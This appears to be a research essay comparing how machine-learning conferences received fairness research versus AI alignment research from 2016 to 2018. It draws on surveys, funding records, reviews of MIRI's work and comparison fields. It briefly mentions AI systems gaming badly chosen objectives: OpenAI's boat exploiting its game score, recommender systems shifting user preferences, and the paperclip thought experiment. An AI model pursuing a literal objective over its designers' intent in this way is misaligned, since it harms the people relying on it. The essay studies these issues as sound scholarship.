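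Some of this reached NIPS 2016, which hosted a symposium called Machine Learning and the Law. In *Post NIPS Reflections*, Neil Lawrence, who chaired the symposium's final panel, praised the work on fairness but worried that its language was far from that of "normal people". He also noticed how far apart lawyers and programmers were, since lawyers sometimes word a rule loosely to leave room for interpretation and programmers can't. *Fair machine learning techniques and the problem of transparency*, from the British research project UnBias, called the connection between machine learning, law and ethics an important topic at the conference and singled out the equal opportunity paper.

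Still, older American law can't by itself explain why interest in fairness took off when it did. Disparate impact was already 45 years old in 2016, and for most of a decade there had been only a trickle of papers on fairness. The law also fitted the famous cases badly. The four-fifths guideline applies to choosing employees, not sentencing defendants, and a constitutional claim of racial discrimination generally requires proof of intent. Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin defendant whose judge had cited a COMPAS score, challenged its use on due process grounds.

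The law's main contributions were probably a vocabulary and readers outside computer science who wanted answers. Researchers did not simply adopt the legal test. The four-fifths guideline compares overall selection rates, much as demographic parity does, and Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity because they thought this was the wrong comparison.

### What machine learning researchers thought of the risk in 2016

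*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed potential reviewers about the long-term effects of advanced AI. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, all of whom had published at NIPS or ICML in 2015, 352 (21 percent) replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016. Asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that the long-run result would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, and a 20 percent chance that it would be extremely good.

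Respondents also read an excerpt from Stuart Russell's argument that a highly advanced system will pursue the objective people give it rather than the one they meant. Each respondent saw only some of the survey's questions, so these percentages are based on fewer than 352 answers.

| Question about Russell's problem | Lower answers | Middle answer | Higher answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it important? | Not real or not important: 30% | Moderately important: 31% | Important or among the most important: 39% |
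| How valuable is it to work on now, compared with other problems in the field? | Less valuable: 63% | As valuable: 28% | More valuable: 8% |
| How hard is it, compared with other problems in the field? | Easier: 26% | As hard: 42% | Harder: 33% |

The second row is the strongest evidence for this section's explanation. Seventy percent of respondents thought the problem was at least moderately important, but nearly as many thought other work was a better use of time for now. If NIPS had drawn six reviewers per paper at random from people with these opinions, about four on average would have considered the problem less valuable to work on than other problems. Nearly nine papers in ten would have had at least one reviewer who thought the problem was unimportant or not real.

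None of the 16 published alignment reviews contains that objection, perhaps because reviewers treated papers on learning rewards as ordinary reinforcement learning, to which Russell's argument hardly applied.

The survey may under-represent the senior researchers who become area chairs, because its respondents had fewer citations on average (2,741 against 4,528) and fewer years in the field (8.6 against 11.1) than a sample of people who did not reply. Opinions also varied widely. According to the blog Slate Star Codex, several respondents were practically certain of human-level AI by 2035, while others gave it a 20 percent chance or less by 2100. The survey also had no matching question about discrimination, so it can't show that the same people would have rated fairness higher.

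### Overpopulation on Mars

Prominent researchers were publicly arguing that AI risk was not urgent. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, gave the most quoted version of this argument in an interview in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He compared working to stop AI from turning evil with working on overpopulation on Mars. He said it might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". Two months before the NIPS deadline, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that Ng had used the comparison again at a conference in March 2016.

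Ng complained in *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?* that fears of such a threat were already leading policymakers to misallocate resources "to address a phantom". Ng wanted people to address a present-day problem, the loss of jobs, but did not mention discrimination. Sharing Ng's impatience with distant risks therefore gave a reviewer no particular reason to favour fairness.

In the autumn of 2016, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when machines would reach superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows, or 41 percent, replied. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5 percent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent expected it in more than 25 years, and 25 percent said never. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon,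 and concluded that few experts saw a threat.

Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" and was still worried. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, not whether it would be dangerous, and that he could as easily have reported that 75 percent of the fellows thought it inevitable. They added that nobody ignores climate change just because its worst effects are decades away, and that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

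In a conciliatory reply, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump. He also told Inverse that it was reasonable to think about malevolent AI on a scale of 50 or 100 years. So the two sides disagreed less about whether the problem was real than about whether anyone should work on it yet, and the survey respondents were also divided on whether to work on it yet.

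Dafoe and Russell are more convincing about timing, since a distant problem may take a long time to solve. Ng's other point, that nobody knew how to work on the problem productively, was harder to dismiss in 2015. The reward learning papers that NIPS accepted over the next three years partly answered it. But a young researcher who had heard only the exchange about Mars could reasonably have concluded that working on the problem would do little for their reputation.

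### How opinion changed after 2016

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, reports a survey of 524 researchers from the autumn of 2019, with a response rate of 17 percent. Most respondents had published at NeurIPS or ICML, many of them in 2018. They rated how important it was for companies and governments to manage each of 13 issues. Bias in criminal justice was among the five they rated most important. They rated value alignment as significantly less important than the American public did.

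Hiring bias, however, came slightly below most of the other issues. This fits poorly with the legal explanation, because American law on disparate impact is most developed for hiring. Researchers seem to have cared more about court cases, where the four-fifths guideline does not apply but ProPublica had reported on individual people.

Concern about safety also grew. In the 2016 survey, just under half of respondents wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that this share was 68 percent in 2022 and 70 percent in 2023. The share who gave Russell's problem one of the top two ratings for importance rose from 39 percent to 54 percent, but respondents still did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems. The median probability they gave to an extremely bad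 outcome stayed at 5 percent.

The 2023 respondents also rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved. Biased systems that make injustice worse ranked sixth for extreme concern, and a powerful AI with badly set goals that causes a catastrophe ranked seventh. By then, any gap in perceived importance between fairness and alignment was small.

Critics object that these surveys miss part of the field. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face complained that the 2023 survey left out two AI ethics conferences, including FAccT, the successor to FAT*. Fairness researchers who had moved to their own venues were therefore less likely to be invited. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the extinction results by noting that four differently worded questions produced similar answers. This suggests that the wording had little effect, but it does not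 address who received the survey.

*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by Karanam, reports that a team at University College London asked over 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6 percent. Bias was the answer for 4.5 percent, alignment and control for 4.0 percent, and existential risk for 3.4 percent. These figures suggest that neither bias nor alignment dominates researchers' worries. The low figure for existential risk does not contradict the other surveys, because somebody can think a catastrophe has a 5 percent chance and still worry more about fraud.

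By 2026 the argument about timing was much weaker. The 2016 respondents had expected that machines would need roughly 80 to 125 years to become able to do an AI researcher's job, depending on where the respondents had studied. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. It warns of "a real risk" that progress will outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The signatories were self-selected, so they are not a sample of reviewers. But *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

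### Failures without victims

Alignment researchers did have failures to show in 2016, such as OpenAI's boat, but it hit only other boats in a game. The failure happened in an experiment and harmed no one, so there was no victim to interview and no grounds for a lawsuit or a complaint to a regulator.

Alignment researchers might have found more serious examples outside the laboratory. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argued that social media programs built to maximise clicks learn to change what users want, an example of a badly chosen objective that affects many people. The alignment papers that NIPS accepted between 2016 and 2018 mostly used grids, games and robots. The lack of an injured party was therefore due partly to the technology of the time and partly to the choice of examples.

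Reviewers called fairness work important about twice as often as alignment work, as one would expect if visible harm made fairness seem more important. But some fairness papers, like alignment papers, had no identifiable victims, and the 2016 paper on bandit problems was theoretical.

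## Did sponsors and community ties affect acceptance?

Fairness and alignment both had wealthy backers between 2014 and 2018, including some of the same companies, so sponsorship doesn't easily explain why reviewers accepted fairness more readily. The two fields differed more in reputation. Fairness researchers were mostly professors and company scientists whom other NIPS authors already knew. Many people first came across alignment through a web forum, a philosopher's book about superintelligent machines, or MIRI.

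### Who paid for fairness research?

Microsoft was involved early in fairness research. Cynthia Dwork worked there when she and her colleagues wrote *Fairness Through Awareness*, and in 2017 she told Rodrigo Ochigame, who was taking her course at Harvard, how she came to the subject. According to Ochigame's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019), Dwork had long worried about discriminatory advertising, but Microsoft managers also encouraged the research. The company was developing a new online advertising system and saw a commercial advantage in a service "free of regulatory problems".

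Company researchers also helped write two of the first three fairness papers at NIPS, in 2016. Hardt was at Google when he co-wrote the equal opportunity paper, and Microsoft researchers co-wrote the one on word embeddings. The third, on bandit problems, came from the University of Pennsylvania, where two of its authors, Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, were established theorists.

Companies sponsored FAT*, the fairness community's conference, from the start. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) found that Google sponsored each of its first three meetings and that Microsoft and Facebook sponsored two each. The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, a $27 million programme based at MIT and Harvard from 2017, also sponsored the conference. Most of the fund's money came from eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, and LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman, who sat on Microsoft's board.

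Several companies publicly adopted fairness in 2018. Microsoft published ethical principles in January, with fairness first on the list. Facebook announced a bias-detection tool called Fairness Flow in May, Google published recommended practices in June, and IBM released AI Fairness 360, a toolkit for finding unwanted bias in datasets and models, in September. These announcements may have made fairness look more like a normal part of an engineer's job, but they can't have started the trend, because NIPS had published a dozen fairness papers before any of them.

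### Who paid for alignment research?

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI at the end of 2015. Both labs employed a few safety researchers by the end of 2016. Researchers from the two labs together wrote two of the eight clear alignment papers that NIPS accepted, one on learning from human preferences and one on Atari games. Three more came from Berkeley.

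Philanthropists paid for much of the rest. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, ran the first large grant competition in the field. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, the institute chose 37 projects from nearly 300 applicants. Three of them, including projects at Berkeley and Oxford, were about learning people's preferences from their behaviour, and another was a MIRI project on superintelligent systems.

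Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism, was the largest funder from 2016. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The table lists Open Philanthropy's main grants alongside the other two programmes.

| When | Backer | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute, mostly with Musk's money | 37 projects in computer science, law, economics and other fields | About $7 million |
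| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | About $5.5 million |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $500,000 |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million over three years |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years |
| From 2017 | MIT–Harvard fund | Ethics and governance of AI, including FAT* | $27 million |

These sums leave out the salaries of company researchers and the government grants that support most university research, and OpenAI could spend its grant on things other than safety. But alignment does not seem to have received less money than fairness from private donors. Without the OpenAI grant, the other alignment rows total nearly $17 million, for a field that had spent about $3.3 million in 2015. The field lacked time for most of this period, because a centre that receives its first grant in the summer of 2016 will not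 have many papers ready for a deadline the following May.

Fairness also had broader corporate support, from Microsoft, Google, Facebook and IBM. A firm that sold advertising or hiring software could discriminate by accident, so it needed people who understood the problem. No company in 2016 sold a product that might resist being switched off, so alignment's corporate support came mainly from two laboratories whose founders expected to build very advanced AI. The broader support for fairness would have produced more authors in the field and more reviewers who had heard of it, even if no sponsor tried to influence decisions.

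### Was fairness convenient for companies?

Some critics think that companies backed fairness because they could accommodate it. Ochigame, who spent 14 months in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, writes that governments can leave a technology to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that don't hurt profits much, or restrict or even ban it. Companies can accept the first two. On this view, research that treats discrimination as a technical fault suits them because they can repair a biased system and keep selling it. While four American cities were banning facial recognition in 2019, Microsoft was lobbying in Washington state for a milder law that required tests for bias.

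The Intercept's most detailed evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016. In late 2018 its staff drafted a statement on a California bill that would end cash bail and make more use of risk scores. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed the scores altogether and objected that the draft treated bias as something better data could fix. The final version added only that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a score alone, without a hearing. Joichi Ito, who ran the Media Lab, complained privately that the partners "water down stuff we try to say".

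Abdalla and Abdalla compared technology companies with the tobacco industry, which had paid for research that drew attention away from smoking. They collected the funding records of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding was known, 19 (58 percent) had received money directly from a large technology company. When past jobs and student funding are included, 32 of the 33 had some financial tie.

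In the same tables, 48 of the 83 AI professors whose funding was known had received company money directly. That is also 58 percent, which weakens the argument. Companies paid for AI research in general, and these figures show no sign that they favoured ethics, although on the broader measure the ethics group was somewhat higher, at 97 percent against 88. Abdalla and Abdalla also found that all but one of the NeurIPS workshops on ethics or fairness from 2015 to 2019 had an organiser with company ties, but they give no figure for workshops on other subjects. They worry that people who depend on a sponsor gradually come to see problems the sponsor's way, but they do not claim that companies meant to distort research.

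Hagendorff and Meding (2020) partly answer this question in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*. They searched 10,772 papers from three leading conferences, published between 2015 and 2019, for terms such as "privacy", "security", "AI safety" and word stems for fairness and ethics. Company and university papers used these terms about equally often, with a barely significant difference of 3.1 percentage points. They conclude that universities are not ethically superior to companies.

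The word search is evidence that company researchers don't ignore social questions, but Ochigame would expect them to write plenty about fairness. Ochigame's complaint is about which remedies they consider, which a word search can't detect. Hagendorff and Meding also found some support for the critics' worry about disclosure. Between 15 and 20 percent of purely academic papers included thanks to a company in their acknowledgements, but only three papers in the whole collection had an explicit conflict-of-interest statement.

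The first FAT* conference provided evidence for both sides. In *Critical reflections on FAT* 2018*, Benthall noted that few papers criticised the largest technology companies directly and that many examined software used by local governments instead. But Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru presented tests showing that commercial face-analysis programs did worst on darker-skinned women. One of the programs came from Microsoft, where Gebru worked. Some of the companies responded by improving their software. Part of the audience considered this a victory, but others found it hard to celebrate because it meant better surveillance.

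Similar worries persisted after the conference became FAccT. In *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), a survey of its community, one participant wanted to limit company researchers' role in organising it, while another pointed out that many good researchers worked in industry. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) cites Young and colleagues, who concluded that corporate capture had led to conflicts of interest in FAccT's peer review. This is the only evidence here about reviewing, and it concerns a different conference and a later period.

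The corporate argument better explains which kind of fairness research did well than why fairness did better than alignment. Papers that adjusted a lender's cut-offs were easier for a company to use than papers that questioned whether it should score people at all. But alignment papers didn't threaten profits either. Google owned DeepMind, and Abdalla and Abdalla count OpenAI as a large technology company. If sponsors simply wanted harmless research, work on a simulated robot that avoids lava should have suited them. Dwork's account suggests, more plausibly, that companies supported fairness research because they had a use for it.

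### Singularities and paperclips

Alignment research was still burdened by its early association with speculation about superhuman AI. Burden et al. recall that the astronomer Martin Rees, in *Our Final Century*, placed two well-known writers on the subject at or beyond "the visionary fringe". Rees compared belief in a coming singularity, a point at which technological progress becomes incomprehensibly fast, to belief in the Rapture. MIRI had "Singularity" in its name until early 2013, and much of the discussion of its ideas took place on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky started in 2009, rather than in journals.

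Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made the subject far better known. In one of its examples, a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth into a paperclip factory. Like the boat race, this illustrates a badly chosen goal, but it is easier to ridicule. Bill Gates and Musk praised the book, and the attention helped the field attract money and people. But the association with superintelligence may also have made machine learning researchers respect the field somewhat less.

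When Open Philanthropy explained its 2016 grant to MIRI, it said that MIRI had often described the alignment problem in ways that made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of it. It added that some had become reluctant to do technical work on the subject "for fear of being associated with MIRI and its ideas". Open Philanthropy gave no examples, but it was a sympathetic funder whose technical advisers worked in machine learning, and it had little to gain by exaggerating.

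### Twelve readers and five results

The same grant came out of the most thorough outside review that any alignment group received in these years. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy recent work and received four papers and one unpublished result, all on the theory of idealised agents. Four technical advisers took part, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, along with eight outside reviewers (seven computer science professors and one graduate student). The paper-by-paper breakdown, however, adds up to only seven outside reviews. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research, and the group then met for a day.

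The advisers judged the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The exception was a paper on how a proof-checking program can reason about its own logic, which its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. The advisers compared the whole output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. They also agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

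Open Philanthropy therefore gave MIRI $500,000 rather than the $1.5 million a year that would have closed much of its funding gap. According to MIRI (2016), this was the largest grant it had received until then. Open Philanthropy gave even that much partly because it distrusted its own verdict. Few people were qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, who had thought about these problems longest, was the most optimistic of the advisers. The selection also leaned towards newer staff, at Open Philanthropy's request.

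The reviewers knew they were reading MIRI's work, so the effect of its reputation can't be separated from the effect of the papers' quality. But several comments make simple hostility to the subject unlikely. Open Philanthropy published many of the reviewers' comments in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). One outside reviewer, who had glanced at a few other MIRI papers, called the authors smart but said that "they have no real computer science sensibilities", yet was "quite enthusiastic" about the general area. Another wanted natural examples in which the paper's algorithm did better than earlier ones, and pointed out that enumerating every proof takes exponential time. Reviewers at NIPS made similar requests of papers in both fields.

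In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, accepted much of this criticism. He agreed that neither of two papers on uncertainty about mathematics was compelling alone. One gave a way to assign probabilities that respect logic, so that the probabilities of two claims known to exclude each other never add up to more than 1. The other gave a way to learn from patterns. For instance, after seeing enough digits of π, its method would assign equal probability to a distant digit being a 5 or a 3. Surprisingly, the simplest methods for the two tasks were incompatible, and trying to reconcile them led to *Logical Induction*.

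A reader who saw only one of the two papers would have missed this, and conference reviewers read one paper at a time. But authors are responsible for explaining why their results matter, and MIRI had chosen to present its ideas in that form.

MIRI's name evidently did not stop one machine learning researcher from admiring its paper *Logical Induction*. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), Open Philanthropy reported a very positive review of the paper from a researcher whom the field generally regarded as outstanding. The review was a large part of the reason for Open Philanthropy's $3.75 million grant to MIRI, although most of the advisers remained sceptical.

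### A rejection in philosophy

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's "Functional Decision Theory", one of MIRI's best-known papers, for a philosophy journal and later published the reasons for his verdict. The case is evidence about how academics received MIRI's work, but philosophy journals and machine learning conferences have different standards.

The paper proposes that an agent should choose as if it were deciding what its decision procedure outputs wherever anyone runs or predicts it. If a blackmailer who predicts people well threatens to ruin you unless you pay a dollar, standard causal decision theory recommends paying, because losing a dollar is better than being ruined. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because blackmailers seldom threaten people who would refuse.

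Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, thinks refusing would be insane once the threat has arrived, but says he did not criticise the paper for that reason. He is rarely convinced even by papers that journals publish. His main complaint was that the theory requires an agent to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it does not give, and the paper never explains how to work out what would follow. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false statement, so the agent could "prove" that either choice makes it rich. Schwarz also said the paper overlooked close predecessors, including David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*, and misdescribed the theories it attacked.

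Schwarz recommended another round of major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper because it had already been through one round and still had serious problems. He denies that they rejected it because Yudkowsky and Soares were outsiders, and adds that highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5 percent of submissions. A referee isn't the best judge of his own prejudices, but Schwarz admired many of Yudkowsky's blog posts, and his objections are specific enough to check. *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory*, a post on LessWrong, calls some of them unfair or plainly wrong. Even if that is right, the paper's omission of its predecessors suggests a subtler disadvantage of working outside a discipline, which is having no colleagues nearby to point out what you should have read.

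### How reputation could reach an anonymous paper

NIPS hid authors' names from reviewers, but a paper's vocabulary and references can reveal where its ideas come from. An informed reviewer could have inferred a good deal about an author's circle from a submission that cited Bostrom and several MIRI technical reports and used a word like "corrigibility". An author who wrote about reward learning and cited Russell's earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning would have looked like anyone else in the field. Reviewers of the accepted papers did not disparage such vocabulary or citations in their reviews.

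Reputation can also help. OpenAI and DeepMind announced their paper on learning from human preferences in June 2017, a few weeks after the NIPS deadline, so its reviewers could easily have found out who wrote it. Two of the three were still lukewarm or negative, but the area chair, who could see the names, accepted it. A chair might trust a famous laboratory to fix a paper's weaknesses, or hesitate to accept a paper from an institute known mainly for its website. No public record shows how often either happened.

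The supply of reviewers probably mattered more. Since authors could volunteer to review, a field with many submissions also supplied many reviewers. Suppose that all of the dozen or so full-time alignment researchers had reviewed in 2016, among 3,242 reviewers, and that the software had assigned six reviewers to each paper at random. The chance that an alignment paper would reach at least one of them is

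$$1-\left(1-\frac{12}{3242}\right)^6 \approx 0.02,$$

or about 2 percent. The real chance was higher, since the software took account of bids and of each reviewer's subject. But the growth of fairness fed on itself in a way that alignment's could not yet do, because each new group of fairness authors could join the next year's reviewers.

Finally, reputation can deter people from writing or submitting papers, an effect that the conference's records don't show. A student who fears being taken for a crank may choose another subject, and an institute that expects reviewers not to understand its work may stop submitting.

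### Why MIRI kept away from conferences

MIRI chose problems partly because academics were unlikely to work on them. Soares wrote that such problems were "often an awkward fit for academia", and hoped that some deep ones would be easy for anyone willing to use unusual methods. Donors saw this as a reason to give. The *2018 AI Safety Literature Review* (2018), written to help them choose between charities, describes MIRI as focusing on mathematics that academics are unlikely to produce. A group that chooses problems this way should expect to publish few conference papers, even if reviewers are fair.

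In November 2018 MIRI went further. MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) announced that most of its results would stay inside the institute unless somebody made a specific decision to release them. It gave several reasons:

- Writing for outsiders took time from research, and MIRI was in a hurry to reduce existential risk.
- Insights about alignment might also help people to build more powerful AI, and it was hard to tell in advance which ones would.
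- Researchers said that they thought more freely in closed retreats, where they did not have to worry about that danger while having an idea.
- Its early results were of little practical use to other people. Most machine learning researchers had no need for a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements.

The second reason is unusual in computer science, and its strength depends on how good the results are. If MIRI's theory had been as far from practice as Open Philanthropy's advisers thought, publishing it would have been fairly safe. MIRI answered that it expected most of its impact to come from cases where the research eventually succeeded, and that nobody could know years ahead where each idea would lead. This answer is coherent, but secrecy also meant fewer outsiders could find mistakes, and MIRI conceded that the policy would make collaboration harder.

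In the announcement, Soares also complained that he knew of no place in AI to publish a paper whose message was that its authors used to be confused about something and were now a little less so. Such a result tends to sound obvious once stated. He admitted that the papers he had written for academic publication did "a pretty bad job" of explaining what the confusion had been, and apologised for it. He was describing something close to a concept paper, and NIPS did accept some concept papers on fairness when reviewers could see what the new concept was for.

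The policy came after NIPS had chosen its 2018 papers, so it can't explain the counts from 2016 to 2018, though MIRI's earlier choices can partly explain them. None of the eight alignment papers came from MIRI's work on agent foundations, although the institute was the largest technical group in the field at the end of 2016. Berkeley's centre, which shared a funder and many concerns with MIRI, submitted papers in the ordinary style of reinforcement learning and had several accepted.

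### A closed community?

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, describe an AI safety community held together by web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions as well as by research. They argue that building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other, and that both are founded on ideas from effective altruism and the study of existential risk. Their study describes the field some years after 2018, when it was much larger, but LessWrong and effective altruist funding were already important in 2016.

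A community like this can support work that nobody else will pay for, which is how alignment research survived before 2014. Its members may also not need to persuade outsiders. An author who gets quick, informed comments on a forum has less reason to spend months preparing a paper for reviewers who may not know the background.

Members of the alignment community disagree about whether their work should be easier for outsiders to follow. *Publish or Perish*, a LessWrong post, urged safety researchers to make their work legible to academics. One commenter compared the field to climate modelling, where outsiders who want to contribute learn the jargon, and argued that much technical work can't easily be explained to people without the background. The commenter admitted that people in the field too often wrote poor forum posts when they should have aimed for clarity, but doubted that peer review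 at machine learning conferences would fix this. Others, who write for both journals and forums, say that writing papers for review forces them to think more clearly.

The comparison with climate modelling works better for a field that outsiders already respect. People learn a specialist language when they expect to gain something from it, and in 2016 few machine learning researchers had reason to expect that from MIRI's. Fairness researchers had already put much of their work into machine learning terms, since their papers reached NIPS as problems about classifiers and error rates. Some of them later worried about isolation too. Respondents in *Four Years of FAccT* feared that a separate conference would cut off people who cared about values from the main body of computer science.

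## What do comparison cases show about the causes?

Fairness and alignment differed in so many ways that comparing only the two can't show which difference mattered. Comparing them with other subjects can help test each explanation. If present-day harm was decisive, for example, the main machine learning conferences should have accepted papers more readily on subjects with many victims than on subjects with none. Exceptions to that pattern would count against the explanation.

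The table compares fairness and alignment with three neighbouring subjects: adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), differential privacy and safe reinforcement learning. Differential privacy mathematically guarantees that a published result reveals little about any one person, and safe reinforcement learning tries to keep an agent within stated limits while it learns or acts. The table also splits fairness and alignment into parts that fared differently. Its entries are rough judgements, and the last column covers numbers of papers because acceptance rates for most of these subjects are unknown.

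| Case | Formal statement | Shared data | Present harm | Law | Lab backing | Academic standing | Main-track papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal fairness, 2016–2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | High | Many |
| Interpretive and legal fairness, 2016–2018 | No | Little | Yes | Yes | Some | High, but mostly outside computer science | Apparently few |
| Adversarial examples | Yes | Yes | Little | Little | Yes | High | Very many |
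| Differential privacy | Yes | Some | Yes | Yes | Yes | High | Many |
| Safe reinforcement learning, 2016–2018 | Yes | Little | Little | Little | Some | High | Some |
| Reward learning for alignment, 2016–2018 | Yes | Little | No | No | Yes | Mixed | Some |
| Agent foundations | Yes | No | No | No | No | Low | Hardly any |
| Alignment of language models, 2023–2026 | Partly | Yes | Some | Beginning | Yes | High | Very many |

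### A popular subject with few victims

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues made an image classifier mistake a dog for an ostrich by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Research on such altered inputs, called adversarial examples, grew very fast. A reading list by the security researcher Carlini (2018) linked to more than 1,000 papers on them by November 2019. Carlini's full list had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A paper on adversarial examples shared the top prize at ICML in 2018.

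Most papers on defences used the same rules. The attacker receives an ordinary picture $x$ with the correct label $y$, and looks for the small change $\delta$ that does the most damage:

$$\delta_{\text{adv}} = \underset{\|\delta\|_p < \epsilon}{\arg\max}\; L(x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here $L$ measures how wrong the classifier is, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. The researcher then reports how often the classifier still gets the altered pictures right.

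In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found well over fifty recent papers that limited attackers to changes too small for people to notice, and called these rules "abstract, toy games". They looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need such a change and found no convincing example. The usual example was a stop sign altered so subtly that only a self-driving car would misread it, but somebody who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. Spammers and people who stream pay-per-view boxing illegally are real attackers, but they can crop, distort or rewrite their material as much as they like. The limit on size was also a poor measure of what people notice, because moving a whole picture by one pixel counts as a large change even though it is hard to see.

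These five critics were insiders. Four worked at Google Brain, including Ian Goodfellow, who had helped to found the subject. They also pointed out that later attacks had shown 18 published defences to be weaker than reported. In February 2020, Carlini wrote in *Are Adversarial Example Defenses Improving?* that he was still worried by how often top conferences accepted defences that did not work.

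The main conferences accepted work on adversarial examples even though the threat was unrealistic and there was no relevant law or injured party. This weakens the view that alignment stayed marginal because its dangers were hypothetical. Work on adversarial examples had a different advantage, in that anybody could download a standard image collection, attack a standard classifier and report a single percentage that the next paper could try to beat.

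The comparison is inexact because adversarial examples revealed a real fault in the best image classifiers of the day, even though the harm from them was mostly hypothetical. A reviewer who had never worried about security could still be disturbed that their own model would fail this way. OpenAI's boat also showed a real fault, but only in one game with one badly chosen score.

### A privacy guarantee that fits in one line

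Differential privacy dates from 2006, when Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith published the idea. A procedure $M$ satisfies it if, for any two databases $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record, and for any set of results $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

The smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the less anybody can learn about whether a particular person's record was there or what it contained.

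An old survey trick satisfies the definition. Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 people whether they have ever defaulted on a loan. Each person tosses a coin in private and tells the truth if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has defaulted says "yes" three times in four, and someone who has not says it once in four. A "yes" is therefore at most three times as likely from one person as from another, which makes $\varepsilon$ about 1.1. The researcher can still estimate how many people have defaulted. If 400 people say "yes", the best estimate is 300, because 300 defaulters would give 225 of those answers on average and the other 700 people would give 175.

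Privacy research had nearly every advantage that fairness had. The harm it addressed was easy to explain, since researchers had identified people in a set of film ratings that Netflix released without names. Privacy law already existed, and large companies used the field's methods. NIPS had a subject area for privacy by 2016. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) sorted papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025 and found 949 whose main subject was privacy, more than for any other topic in AI ethics.

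A case with every advantage can't show which one mattered, but differential privacy weakens the explanation that a field needed a shared benchmark to be accepted. Much of the early work consisted of theorems, and there was no common dataset on which methods competed. Readers could check a proof without trusting the author, just as they could check benchmark results for adversarial examples. Doubts about practical usefulness did not prevent the subject from being accepted either. According to an ICLR 2026 paper listed in papers.cool's *ICLR.2026*, the practical effectiveness of differential privacy for language models remains unclear, and the organisers chose that paper as one of 224 talks.

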